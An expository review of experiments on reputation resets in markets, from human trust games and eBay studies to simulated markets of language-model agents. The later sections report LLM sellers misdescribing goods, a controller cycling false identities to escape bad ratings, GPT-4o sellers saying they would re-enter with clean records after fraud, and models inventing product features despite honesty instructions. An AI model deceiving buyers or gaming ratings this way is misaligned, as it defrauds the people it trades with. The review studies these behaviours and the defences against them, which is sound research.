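Wibral divided 288 students into 24 sessions of twelve. Six people in each session were buyers and six were sellers, and they kept these roles for 20 rounds of the trust game. Both players started each round with 10 units, and Wibral tripled whatever the buyer sent. After each round, everyone got a new partner at random.

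Eight sessions had no ratings. In another eight, a buyer who had sent anything had to rate the seller as good, neutral or bad, and later buyers saw the seller's rating totals and latest rating. In the remaining eight, a seller could also erase his ratings at the start of any round, free of charge. The buyer then saw only that the seller was a new player.

If everyone had started together, this label would have revealed which sellers had erased their ratings. So only three buyers and three sellers began in the first round, and one more of each joined in each of rounds 4, 8 and 13. Participants knew that others would join, but not when or how many.

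| | No ratings | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 5.16 | 7.04 | 6.00 |
| Buyers' average return on what they sent | 16% | 61% | 36% |
| Rounds in which the buyer sent nothing | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Buyers' average earnings per round | 11.07 | 14.49 | 12.33 |
| Sellers' average earnings per round | 19.25 | 19.58 | 19.67 |

Buyers clearly sent more and earned higher returns with permanent ratings than with no ratings. The evidence that letting sellers erase their ratings did harm is weaker, because each market had only eight sessions. Tests comparing permanent with erasable ratings, with each session counted as one observation, gave p = 0.09 for the amount sent and p = 0.06 for both the return and the share of rounds in which buyers sent nothing. A regression on the individual transactions gave stronger evidence that returns were lower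 with erasable ratings (p = 0.02). Returns also varied widely between sessions with erasable ratings. Buyers lost 6% of what they sent in one session and gained 81% in another, as much as in the best session with permanent ratings.

It is also uncertain whether erasable ratings were better than none. The difference in the amount sent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and the p-value for the difference in returns was between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the method. If the averages are accurate, buyers with erasable ratings got 37% of the extra earnings that permanent ratings brought. Sellers earned about the same in all three markets, so buyers bore the whole cost of the erasures.

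### When sellers erased their ratings

In the market with erasable ratings, buyers sent an average of 6.79 units to sellers with one more good rating than bad, 4.89 to sellers with equal numbers, and 3.29 to sellers with one more bad rating than good. They sent 4.88 to new players. A seller could therefore expect to receive more by erasing his ratings as soon as the bad ones outnumbered the good.

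Most sellers seem to have understood this. They erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could, and 63% of these erasures came when they were exactly one bad rating down. Sellers in that position erased their ratings 86% of the time.

Another 25% of erasures came when a seller had as many good ratings as bad ones, possibly because some sellers built trust before exploiting it. When a seller's latest rating was good, buyers sent him almost 1.3 units more than his rating totals alone would explain. He could share generously in one round, keep everything in the next, and then erase both ratings. Buyers' returns fit this tactic. They made a loss on names that lasted one round, while on names that lasted two to five rounds they made a profit at first and a loss in the final round.

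Sellers fell roughly into two groups. Some erased their ratings at most once and returned a good deal to buyers, while others erased them often and returned little. Wibral attributes the lower average return in this market to the sellers who kept erasing their ratings.

Sellers who erased their ratings also hurt real newcomers, who made up only 10% of the sellers labelled as new after the first round. Real newcomers gave buyers an average return of 40%, not far below the 52% from sellers with ratings. Sellers who had erased their ratings gave buyers an average loss of 10%. Buyers couldn't tell the two groups apart, so they sent all sellers labelled as new 4.88 units on average, compared with 7.38 in the market with permanent ratings.

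Buyers also seem to have lowered their standards when sellers could erase ratings. They tended to rate a seller as bad if the buyer's return was below 59% when ratings were permanent, but only if it was below 19% when ratings were erasable. A seller who split the tripled money equally gave the buyer a return of 50%, so he would usually have got a bad rating if ratings were permanent and a neutral one if he could erase them.

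### Not enough distrust

In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, established players treat newcomers badly enough that nobody gains by cheating and changing names. Buyers in Wibral's experiment distrusted new names, but not enough to remove that gain. When sellers could erase their ratings, those who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 units per round, while those who collected more good ratings earned 18.39 (p = 0.02). When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned 19.75 and 19.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

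Sellers with mostly good ratings gained 8.39 units per round from trading, on top of the 10 they started with. A seller who kept everything and erased his ratings after every round would have gained about 14.6 units, three times the 4.88 that buyers sent to new names. By a rough calculation, buyers would have had to send new names no more than about 2.8 units to bring his gain down to 8.39.

They came closer in a simpler game, which Wibral ran with 48 people in each of two markets. The buyer decided whether to buy, and if he did, the seller decided whether to ship the goods or keep them. Each player got 35 points if there was no purchase and 50 if the seller shipped. If the seller kept the goods, he got 70 and the buyer got nothing. Buyers saw a seller's past actions instead of ratings.

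Buyers bought from new names 52% of the time when sellers could erase this history, and 96% of the time when sellers could not. At the 52% rate, a seller who cheated and erased his history every round would have earned about 53 points per round, slightly more than the 50 an honest seller would earn if he made a sale every round. The cheating seller would have earned less than 50 if buyers had bought from new names less than 43% of the time. Sellers shipped 69% of purchases, so buyers earned an average of 34.5 points when they bought, slightly less than the 35 they earned when they didn't.

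One reason buyers in the trust game didn't distrust new names more may be that their losses were small. The average return from new sellers, 90% of whom had erased their ratings, was about −5%. On 4.88 units, that is a loss of about a quarter of a unit, which is hard to notice when a buyer can lose everything she sent or double it in a single transaction. There is little sign that buyers learned to be especially cautious because sellers could erase their ratings. They sent 0.8 units less over the last ten rounds than over the first ten, but the amount also fell by 0.7 in the other two markets.

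Buyers also had little selfish reason to make newcomers pay dues, unlike the veterans in Friedman and Resnick's model. A buyer who sent nothing to new names would save a quarter of a unit each time, but this would deter sellers from erasing their ratings only if most other buyers did the same. Wibral adds that some buyers may have felt it was wrong to treat a newcomer as badly as possible.

This experiment is not a strict test of the theory, because the theory describes a large community with no fixed end, while Wibral's markets had at most twelve people and a known last round. Purely selfish players who reasoned perfectly would never have traded in these markets. But 11 of the 34 sellers who received money in the last round still gave the buyer a return of at least 50%, and this fairness helps explain why trade survived.

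### What buyers learned from their own losses

The ratings described the seller a buyer was facing. Her own past losses came mostly from other sellers, but they still affected how much she sent. After adjusting for the seller's ratings and the round, Wibral found that each past loss lowered the amount by 0.83 units when ratings were permanent, about twice as much as one more bad rating on the seller's record did. When sellers could erase their ratings, each past loss lowered the amount by only about 0.25 units.

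Buyers therefore treated a loss to one seller as evidence about sellers in general, much as the pooled learner in the opening example does with newcomers. Oddly, they did this most when ratings were permanent, where they needed it least because they could already use sellers' records to decide whom to avoid. Losses were more common with erasable ratings, so each one may have surprised buyers less.

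This caution was expensive where ratings were permanent. If the money that buyers held back would also have earned the average return of 61%, a single loss cost a buyer another half a unit in every later round. A dishonest seller in this market also harmed honest sellers, even though buyers could tell the two apart.

### A small charge for hiding

If buyers don't impose high enough dues, the organisers of a market could charge for a new name. Kamei tested such a charge in *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, an experiment with 236 people at the University of Michigan. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, and a computer randomly paired the members of each group every period. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, two cheats earned 10 each, and a player who cheated a cooperator earned 30. Each period had a 5% chance of being the last. Everyone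 played five such games, each with new people.

Each player had an identification number. In some groups partners always saw it, but in others players decided every period whether to show or hide it. If a player hid it, his partner knew only that he was one of the other three group members, and his action that period never entered his record. Hiding was free in some groups and cost 2 points in others. Kamei also varied whether players saw only a partner's past actions toward them or his past actions toward anyone in the group.

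| Who saw a player's record | Cost of hiding | How often players hid | Cooperation compared with groups where nobody could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those he had met | free | 39.5% | 31.9 percentage points lower |
| Only those he had met | 2 points | 3.3% | no significant difference |
| The whole group | free | 30.0% | 18.6 percentage points lower |
| The whole group | 2 points | 2.9% | no significant difference |

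Most players who hid were planning to cheat. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamei (2015) reports that they cooperated only 5% to 12.5% of the time. When only past partners saw the records and hiding was free, cooperation was no higher than in groups where nobody had a visible identification number.

The charge had the largest effect in these groups, raising cooperation by more than 30 percentage points in every game. Where the whole group saw the records, players learned to show their numbers even when hiding was free, and by the last two games they hid them only a little more than 10% of the time. The charge raised overall cooperation only slightly in those groups, although it made cooperation grow faster from one game to the next.

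A charge of 2 points was surprisingly enough. Cheating a cooperator brought 5 extra points, so a player who paid to hide and then cheated still gained 3. By Friedman and Resnick's rule, the charge would have to be at least 5 divided by the 95% chance of another period, or about 5.3 points. Kamei suggests that people find a free option especially tempting, and points to similar behaviour among shoppers offered something for nothing.

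The charge of 2 points may also have changed players' choices, even if they ignored later periods, because hiding and cheating would otherwise have earned about as much as showing one's number and cooperating. Where only past partners saw the records, players who showed their numbers cooperated with 36% of the partners who hid and 64.5% of those who didn't. Against such a player, hiding and cheating would have earned 17.2 points on average before the charge. Showing one's number and cooperating would have earned between 16 and 20, if a cooperator whose partner cheats gets between 0 and 10 points.

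Hiding differs from an identity reset in two ways. Kamei's groups had no newcomers, so players could tell that anyone without a number was hiding it. A player who hid also kept his old record and could use it again in the next period. Hiding is therefore more like cheating from a second account than abandoning an only account. Each treatment had just two sessions, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

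### New names on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment that measured what it costs an eBay seller to trade under a new name. The seller was one of the researchers, a dealer in vintage postcards whose regular account had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts, prepared pairs of similar lots, and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name. He gave every buyer the same service.

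In 198 pairs of lots, 63% of those listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names (p = 0.07). After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots listed under the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to almost 19% more.

We can treat this discount as the dues a new seller pays. On a lot that sells for $15 under a new name, he gives up about $1.20. Suppose that under his old name he took the money for a similar lot and kept the postcards, which had cost him $7.50. He would have to sell about six lots at this discount to lose what he gained. The discount would deter him only if it lasted for at least that many sales, and for more if he had cheated many buyers at once. Jin and Kato, in a study Wibral mentions, saw several eBay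 sellers of baseball cards build up their reputations and then fail to deliver on many simultaneous auctions.

Buyers may have offered less to the new names for reasons other than fear of fraud. They may have expected an inexperienced seller to describe the cards badly or pack them carelessly. Wibral also points out that some buyers may have been regular customers of the established name and known from their own dealings that it was reliable.

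In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. They then sold 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair sold through a new account with complaints and the other through a new account without them. The complaints made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay. Yet a complaint in a short record is a useful warning. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings on one day in 1999, those with one earlier neutral or negative rating got another on 2.5% of their sales, while those with none got one on 0.7%. Buyers may have overlooked the warning, or 35 pairs may have been too few to detect their reaction. If buyers do ignore a first complaint, a new seller has no reason to change his name after getting one.

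### Sellers who leave

Sellers with longer histories do seem to lose sales after a first complaint. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that when a seller first received negative feedback, his weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers who left received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average.

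We would expect this pattern if sellers exploited a name before abandoning it, as they did in Wibral's market. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu mention that sellers who leave may come back under a new identity, but they drew this possibility from their model and did not trace any returning sellers. The same pattern would also appear if complaints drove away sellers who had meant to stay, or if a failing business shipped its last orders late and then closed.

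The earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper also suggests that some sellers build a record by buying first. At the time of the postcard experiment, eBay combined a user's ratings as a buyer and as a seller. A cheat who returned under a new identity could therefore avoid some of the disadvantage of being a newcomer by making a few cheap purchases and paying promptly.

### What sales data cannot reveal

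Researchers can't tell returning sellers from real newcomers any better than buyers can, so resets are very hard to study outside the laboratory. A website might link some accounts through bank details or delivery addresses, but it would mostly catch sellers who were careless about hiding the connection. Even a complete list of resets would not show how buyers and sellers would have behaved if nobody could change names. As Wibral notes, that would require comparing the same rating system with and without resets.

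In 2015, Kamei described the effect of charging for new accounts as an open question because nobody had the data to answer it. Comparing websites is a poor substitute for that data. At the time, eBay let people have several accounts and Amazon did not, but the two sites differed in many other ways.

A lack of bad records is weak evidence that sellers are honest. Wibral cites a study of half.com that found very few sellers with more negative ratings than positive ones. His own market with erasable ratings would have looked much the same to an outsider, because most sellers erased their ratings as soon as the negative ones outnumbered the positive. But in 15% of the dealings in that market, the buyer sent money and got nothing back.

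A website's sales data also leave out people who were too suspicious to buy, whereas Wibral could count the rounds in which a buyer sent nothing. He cites a 2004 European Commission survey in which 21% of people in the 15 countries then in the EU said they didn't buy online because they didn't trust the internet. We can't tell from the survey how much of this distrust was due to sellers who changed their names.

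## Language-model buyers facing a seller with many names

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built a market out of language models and let a single controller run up to nine of its twelve sellers. Because they built the market themselves, they know who controls every name in it. They call it the Lemon Market, after the economist George Akerlof's theory of how sellers of bad used cars can drive out sellers of good ones.

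### Buying cars from strangers

Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers for 50 rounds. Each car was in poor, fair, good or mint condition, and only its seller knew which. A buyer saw up to five randomly chosen listings and could buy one car or none. Each listing included a description, a price and the seller's rating. After a purchase, the buyer learned the car's true condition and could vote the seller up or down. The rating was the share of upvotes among the last ten votes the seller received. Each buyer also saw its own last ten purchases, with the price and quality of each.

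The controller's sellers offered only poor cars and described them as better ones, using five writing styles so the listings would not look alike. When a name's rating fell below 0.3, the controller replaced that name with a new one that started at 0.8. Karten and colleagues gave the controller zero, three, six or nine names and ran each setting three times. All the sellers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

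A mint car was worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. A buyer who paid $45,000 for a car described as mint gained $5,000 if the description was true and lost $40,000 if the car was poor. It should have bought only if it put the chance of a true description above 8/9 (about 89%), a much stricter threshold than the 2/3 in the opening example.

When the seller had three false names, deceptive sales made up less than 5% of all revenue, whichever model was buying. With nine names, they made up 10% to 17%, and the false sellers did better against Claude and GPT buyers than against Gemini buyers. The number of bids fell from about ten per round to about six.

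Karten and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to keep the market honest, but the buyers did much better than chance. With nine false names, three quarters of the sellers were dishonest, so buyers choosing at random would have given them about 75% of the revenue. The false names' share could also have risen without buyers becoming worse at spotting deceivers. If a false name always earned 6% as much as an honest seller, three false names among nine honest sellers would take 2% of the revenue and nine among three would take 15%, both of which fit the results.

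Buyers could still have done better by using the ratings. With Gemini buyers, honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the false names averaged between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues report that buyers did not use this gap systematically and bought from some sellers whose ratings should have put them off.

Part of the fall in trade was unavoidable. If every seller lists one car and nine of the twelve are false, five random listings include no honest seller 16% of the time, and a careful buyer should then buy nothing. But bids fell by about 40%, so buyers probably turned down some honest cars as well. This cost them little, because a genuine mint car earned them only $7,500 even at the lowest usual price, $42,500.

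### Whether the new names made a difference

Karten and colleagues describe replacing names as a way to reset the rating that buyers rely on. Their results don't show how much this helped the controller, partly because the researchers don't report how often names were replaced.

Buyers made six bids per round, or about 300 in a game. If 10% to 17% of those bids led to deceptive purchases, the controller made roughly 30 to 51 sales, or three to six for each of the nine places its false names held in the market. The number of resets depends on how the starting rating of 0.8 combines with real votes. If that rating disappeared at the first real vote, one downvote would take a new name to zero, and nearly every sale could lead to a reset. If it counted as eight upvotes out of ten, a name would need at least six downvotes to fall below 0.3, and many names would never have been replaced.

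The average rating of 0.4 to 0.5 fits gradual decline better, since names replaced after one bad vote would mostly be rated 0.8. But it doesn't prove that resets were rare. A name that loses 0.1 with each downvote and is replaced once it falls below 0.3 averages 0.55 over its life, which isn't far from the reported range.

The study also never required the false sellers to keep their names. Adding more false sellers both gave the controller more identities and put more bad cars on the market, so nine independent cheats with permanent names might have earned just as much.

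It is also unclear how much buyers could learn about particular sellers. Karten and colleagues anonymised the names to avoid revealing who was false. They gave sellers numbered labels in their sample prompt but don't state whether a seller kept its label from round to round. If sellers kept their labels, a buyer could avoid any seller that had cheated it in its last ten purchases. Otherwise, the buyer had only the ratings and whatever it had learned about suspicious listings in general.

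In *Agent Bazaar*, an undergraduate thesis on the same project, Crow (2026) writes that buyers detect fraud from descriptions and pricing patterns. A buyer who relies on these doesn't need to remember sellers, and a new name doesn't hide a suspicious description. This would explain how buyers avoided most false listings without using ratings much. Karten and colleagues also ran games in which buyers saw no ratings, which could help test this explanation, but they don't report the results.

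### An experiment that would isolate the reset

To measure the effect of resets, researchers could run the same market under two rules, with six false sellers each time. In one version, every seller keeps its name for the whole game. In the other, the controller can replace a name whenever its rating falls below the limit. Both versions should use the same cars, prices and random samples of listings, and every seller should keep a stable label for as long as it keeps its name. The difference in deceptive sales would then be the effect of the reset.

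The market would also need honest newcomers. In the Lemon Market the honest sellers stayed throughout, so after the first few rounds any name that reappeared at the starting rating of 0.8 belonged to the controller. A buyer could safely have refused all such names, but not if honest newcomers were also joining. If some honest sellers left and others arrived at the same starting rating, researchers could count how many of the honest newcomers buyers turned away. They could then lower the starting rating and see whether that deterred the controller more than it harmed honest newcomers.

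The games would have to last long enough for the seller to use up names, and three runs would probably be too few. If the deceptive share of revenue typically varied by 5 percentage points from run to run, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 16 runs under each rule. Those 32 games would be affordable. *Open Agent Bazaar*, a public version of the market from the software company Swarms, already includes the replacement rule and calls a model once per agent in each round. A game with 24 agents and 50 rounds therefore takes about 1,200 calls, and 32 games take fewer than 40,000.

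### Warning and training the buyers

Karten and colleagues tried two ways to make buyers more careful. One was a prompt that turned a buyer into a "Skeptical Guardian". In it, they listed the usual prices for each condition, warned the buyer that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and told it to weigh the description, the rating and its own past purchases. They also reminded the buyer that it could wait for a better offer.

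With six false names and Gemini buyers, the prompt lowered the deceptive sellers' share of revenue by about 30% in relative terms. Buyers as a group went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The amount of trade stayed about the same, so the prompt seems to have made buyers better at choosing between sellers rather than more suspicious of all of them.

A buyer can use the price list to catch a seller who asks $30,000 for a car described as fair, since fair cars usually cost $14,000 to $26,000. But if the seller describes and prices a poor car as mint, the buyer needs the rating or some clue in the wording. The prompt combined all this advice, so the result doesn't show which part helped. The advice about prices and descriptions would work equally well after a name change, but the advice about ratings would not.

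The other approach was to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning. The model played many games, and training adjusted it towards choices that scored well. Detecting false sellers made up 40% of the score, the buyer's gains 30%, and the health of the market 30%. The trained buyer played alongside eleven untrained ones. Karten and colleagues raised the number of false names from three to about seven as it improved.

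Detection rose slightly, from 88% before training to 92% after it, and varied between 87% and 95% during training. The trained buyer maintained its detection rate as the market became harder, which is better evidence of learning than the four-point gain.

A buyer can also detect more deceivers by refusing almost everyone. Karten and colleagues argue that this buyer didn't do so, because its rate of honest purchases stayed between 17% and 33% during training, while its rate of deceptive purchases was 11%. They don't define these rates. If they are shares of rounds, about 25% to 40% of the cars it bought came from deceivers, which would be a poor result. If they are shares of the listings it saw, 17% to 33% isn't especially cautious, because it could buy only one of up to five cars in each round.

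The controller had no chance to adapt to the trained buyer, whereas a real deceiver would look for descriptions that the buyer still believed. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their training against opponents who keep learning.

### Sellers who choose to start again

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let sellers decide when to replace a name, which the rules had determined in the Lemon Market. Their market ran for ten rounds with ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each condition five times.

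Sellers decided what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, while the platform fixed the prices. The table shows what each sale brought.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. From a certain round onwards, a seller could also re-enter the market with a fresh reputation.

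In every round, Lei and colleagues interviewed each seller about ways to exploit the ratings. They kept these interviews out of the sellers' memories so that the questions would not affect later behaviour.

| What the seller would do | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Sell low quality if this were the last round | 100% |
| Re-enter with a clean record after many bad reviews | 63% |
| Sell low quality at the start, before buyers can see a record | 43% |
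| Cut prices to build a high rating quickly | 23% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16% |

The 63% figure reflects what sellers said they would do in an imagined situation. Every seller, even one that had been honest, was told that it had accumulated many negative reviews through past fraud and was then offered a way to erase them. The figure doesn't show that 63% of sellers planned to cheat and start again.

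Lei and colleagues also counted how often sellers re-entered, which averaged 10.6 times per run out of 100 decisions. This is much less than 63%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because sellers could not re-enter in the early rounds and many had few bad ratings to erase. A better comparison would be how often sellers with mostly bad ratings re-entered, which Wibral could report for his human sellers.

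Re-entry brought these sellers no benefit. The buyers had $600 to spend in each round, and all the sellers together could offer at most $270 worth of low-quality goods at honest prices. Every product sold, whatever the seller's rating. The instructions allowed a seller only one action per round, so one that re-entered apparently gave up that round's sales. Four honest high-quality sales would have earned it $16. Sellers had been told that a better rating might attract more buyers, and some paid to erase a bad one though no one had suggested a plan of fraud. This shows that GPT-4o will reset an identity on its own initiative, but not that the reset would fool buyers.

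The sellers were also far more honest than the profit available from deception would suggest. A seller could earn $54 per round by making nine low-quality products and advertising them all as high quality. If all ten sellers had done this throughout, they would have earned $5,400 per run. In the comparison with guarantees described below, sellers who faced only ratings earned $1,234, and about 13% of their sales were deceptive.

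### Guarantees that a seller can lose

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a guarantee, which they call a warrant, to any product. For a product advertised as high quality, the seller put up $8. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and won the $8 if the challenge succeeded. A successful challenge therefore turned the seller's $6 profit from deception into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share p of false guarantees, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from deception, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when p is above one quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since they know what they received and gain $7 each time.

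| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deception accounted for 23% of sellers' profits without guarantees and 5% with them. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human buyers in which guarantees also reduced cheating by language-model sellers.

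The threat of losing $8 can't fully explain the improvement. Guarantees were optional and everything sold, so a seller could make a false claim without a guarantee and still earn $6. Sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without a guarantee. Or the instructions may have prompted more honesty by explaining how a false claim could lose money. A version in which buyers couldn't afford everything would help separate these explanations, because products without guarantees could then go unsold.

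The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the runs with interviews, sellers under ratings alone listed an average of 131.6 deceptive products, almost three times the 45.8 they listed under ratings alone in the runs used for comparison with guarantees. In other runs, where sellers could talk to one another and received messages about higher fees, a price war or urgent debts, deceptive sales under ratings alone averaged only 7.4 to 9.8. These differences between versions of the ratings-only market are larger than the effect of the guarantees, and Lei and colleagues don't explain them.

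Guarantees still helped in two of these three situations. They cut deceptive sales from 7.4 to none when fees rose and from 9.6 to 1.0 when sellers were in debt. In the price war, deceptive sales fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When sellers can change names for free, a guarantee has an advantage over a rating because a seller that cheats loses money on the sale itself and can't escape the loss by changing its name afterwards. An honest newcomer can also offer the same guarantee as an established seller, without having to accept poor treatment first. But a guarantee, like a deposit, requires somebody to decide who has cheated. In this simulation, a challenge cost $1 and was always decided correctly, whereas disputes over real services are much harder to settle.

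### Newer models in related markets

GPT-4o is much older than the buyers in the Lemon Market, so sellers running on it may be a poor guide to current ones. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 in markets for expert services, such as repairs, where a customer may not know even afterwards whether it got what it needed. When the agents dealt only once, most of these markets broke down, except where providers were liable for what they delivered. Liability, like a guarantee, doesn't depend on a record of past dealings, so it can protect a customer that will never recognise the provider again.

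Instructions to be honest appear to be much less effective. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings in competition with one another and invented features in 63% to 80% of listings even when instructed to be honest.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see complaints but can't check sellers' claims. It lowers a seller's rating only for complaints above a rate of about 7.5%, roughly what an honest seller might get from mistaken complaints. The same excess lowers a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as a rating near zero, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. After their rating fell, merchants also received a short note asking them to reconsider what might have lost them sales. Merchants subject to both the penalty and the note invented far fewer features, while those whose ratings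 stayed high whatever they did kept inventing them. Stating the penalty in the instructions, without the note, did not produce the same self-correction.

If sellers could change names freely, that would undermine this penalty too, because the merchants were responding to the loss of later sales. Trusted sellers, who are penalized more severely, would have even more reason to change names after being caught.

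### Limiting what extra names can take

Some recent designs are meant to make extra names useless without requiring the buyer to spot them. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a network in which each agent limits how far it trusts every other agent. A buyer can pay a stranger only as much as the limits along the paths between them allow.

Suppose a buyer trusts one partner up to $50, and that partner trusts a deceiver up to $5. The deceiver can create a thousand names that trust one another without limit, but they all share one $5 connection to the buyer. To take more, the deceiver has to win more trust from someone outside its group. Changing names doesn't help, because a new name starts with no connection.

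*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to rate sellers from past payments instead of reviews. The study analysed 66 million payments between AI agents and service providers, worth $6.1 million and averaging about nine cents each. A provider's rating depends on how past payments connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, manipulation cost the attacker about 20% of those buyers' total spending. On this basis, Ramji and colleagues estimate that their ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method that relies on buyers with similar purchases.

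Like a fee for a new name, this burden deters only deceivers for whom it outweighs the gain from a good rating. Honest newcomers also start without connections, so a buyer has no path to trusting them until someone better connected deals with them.
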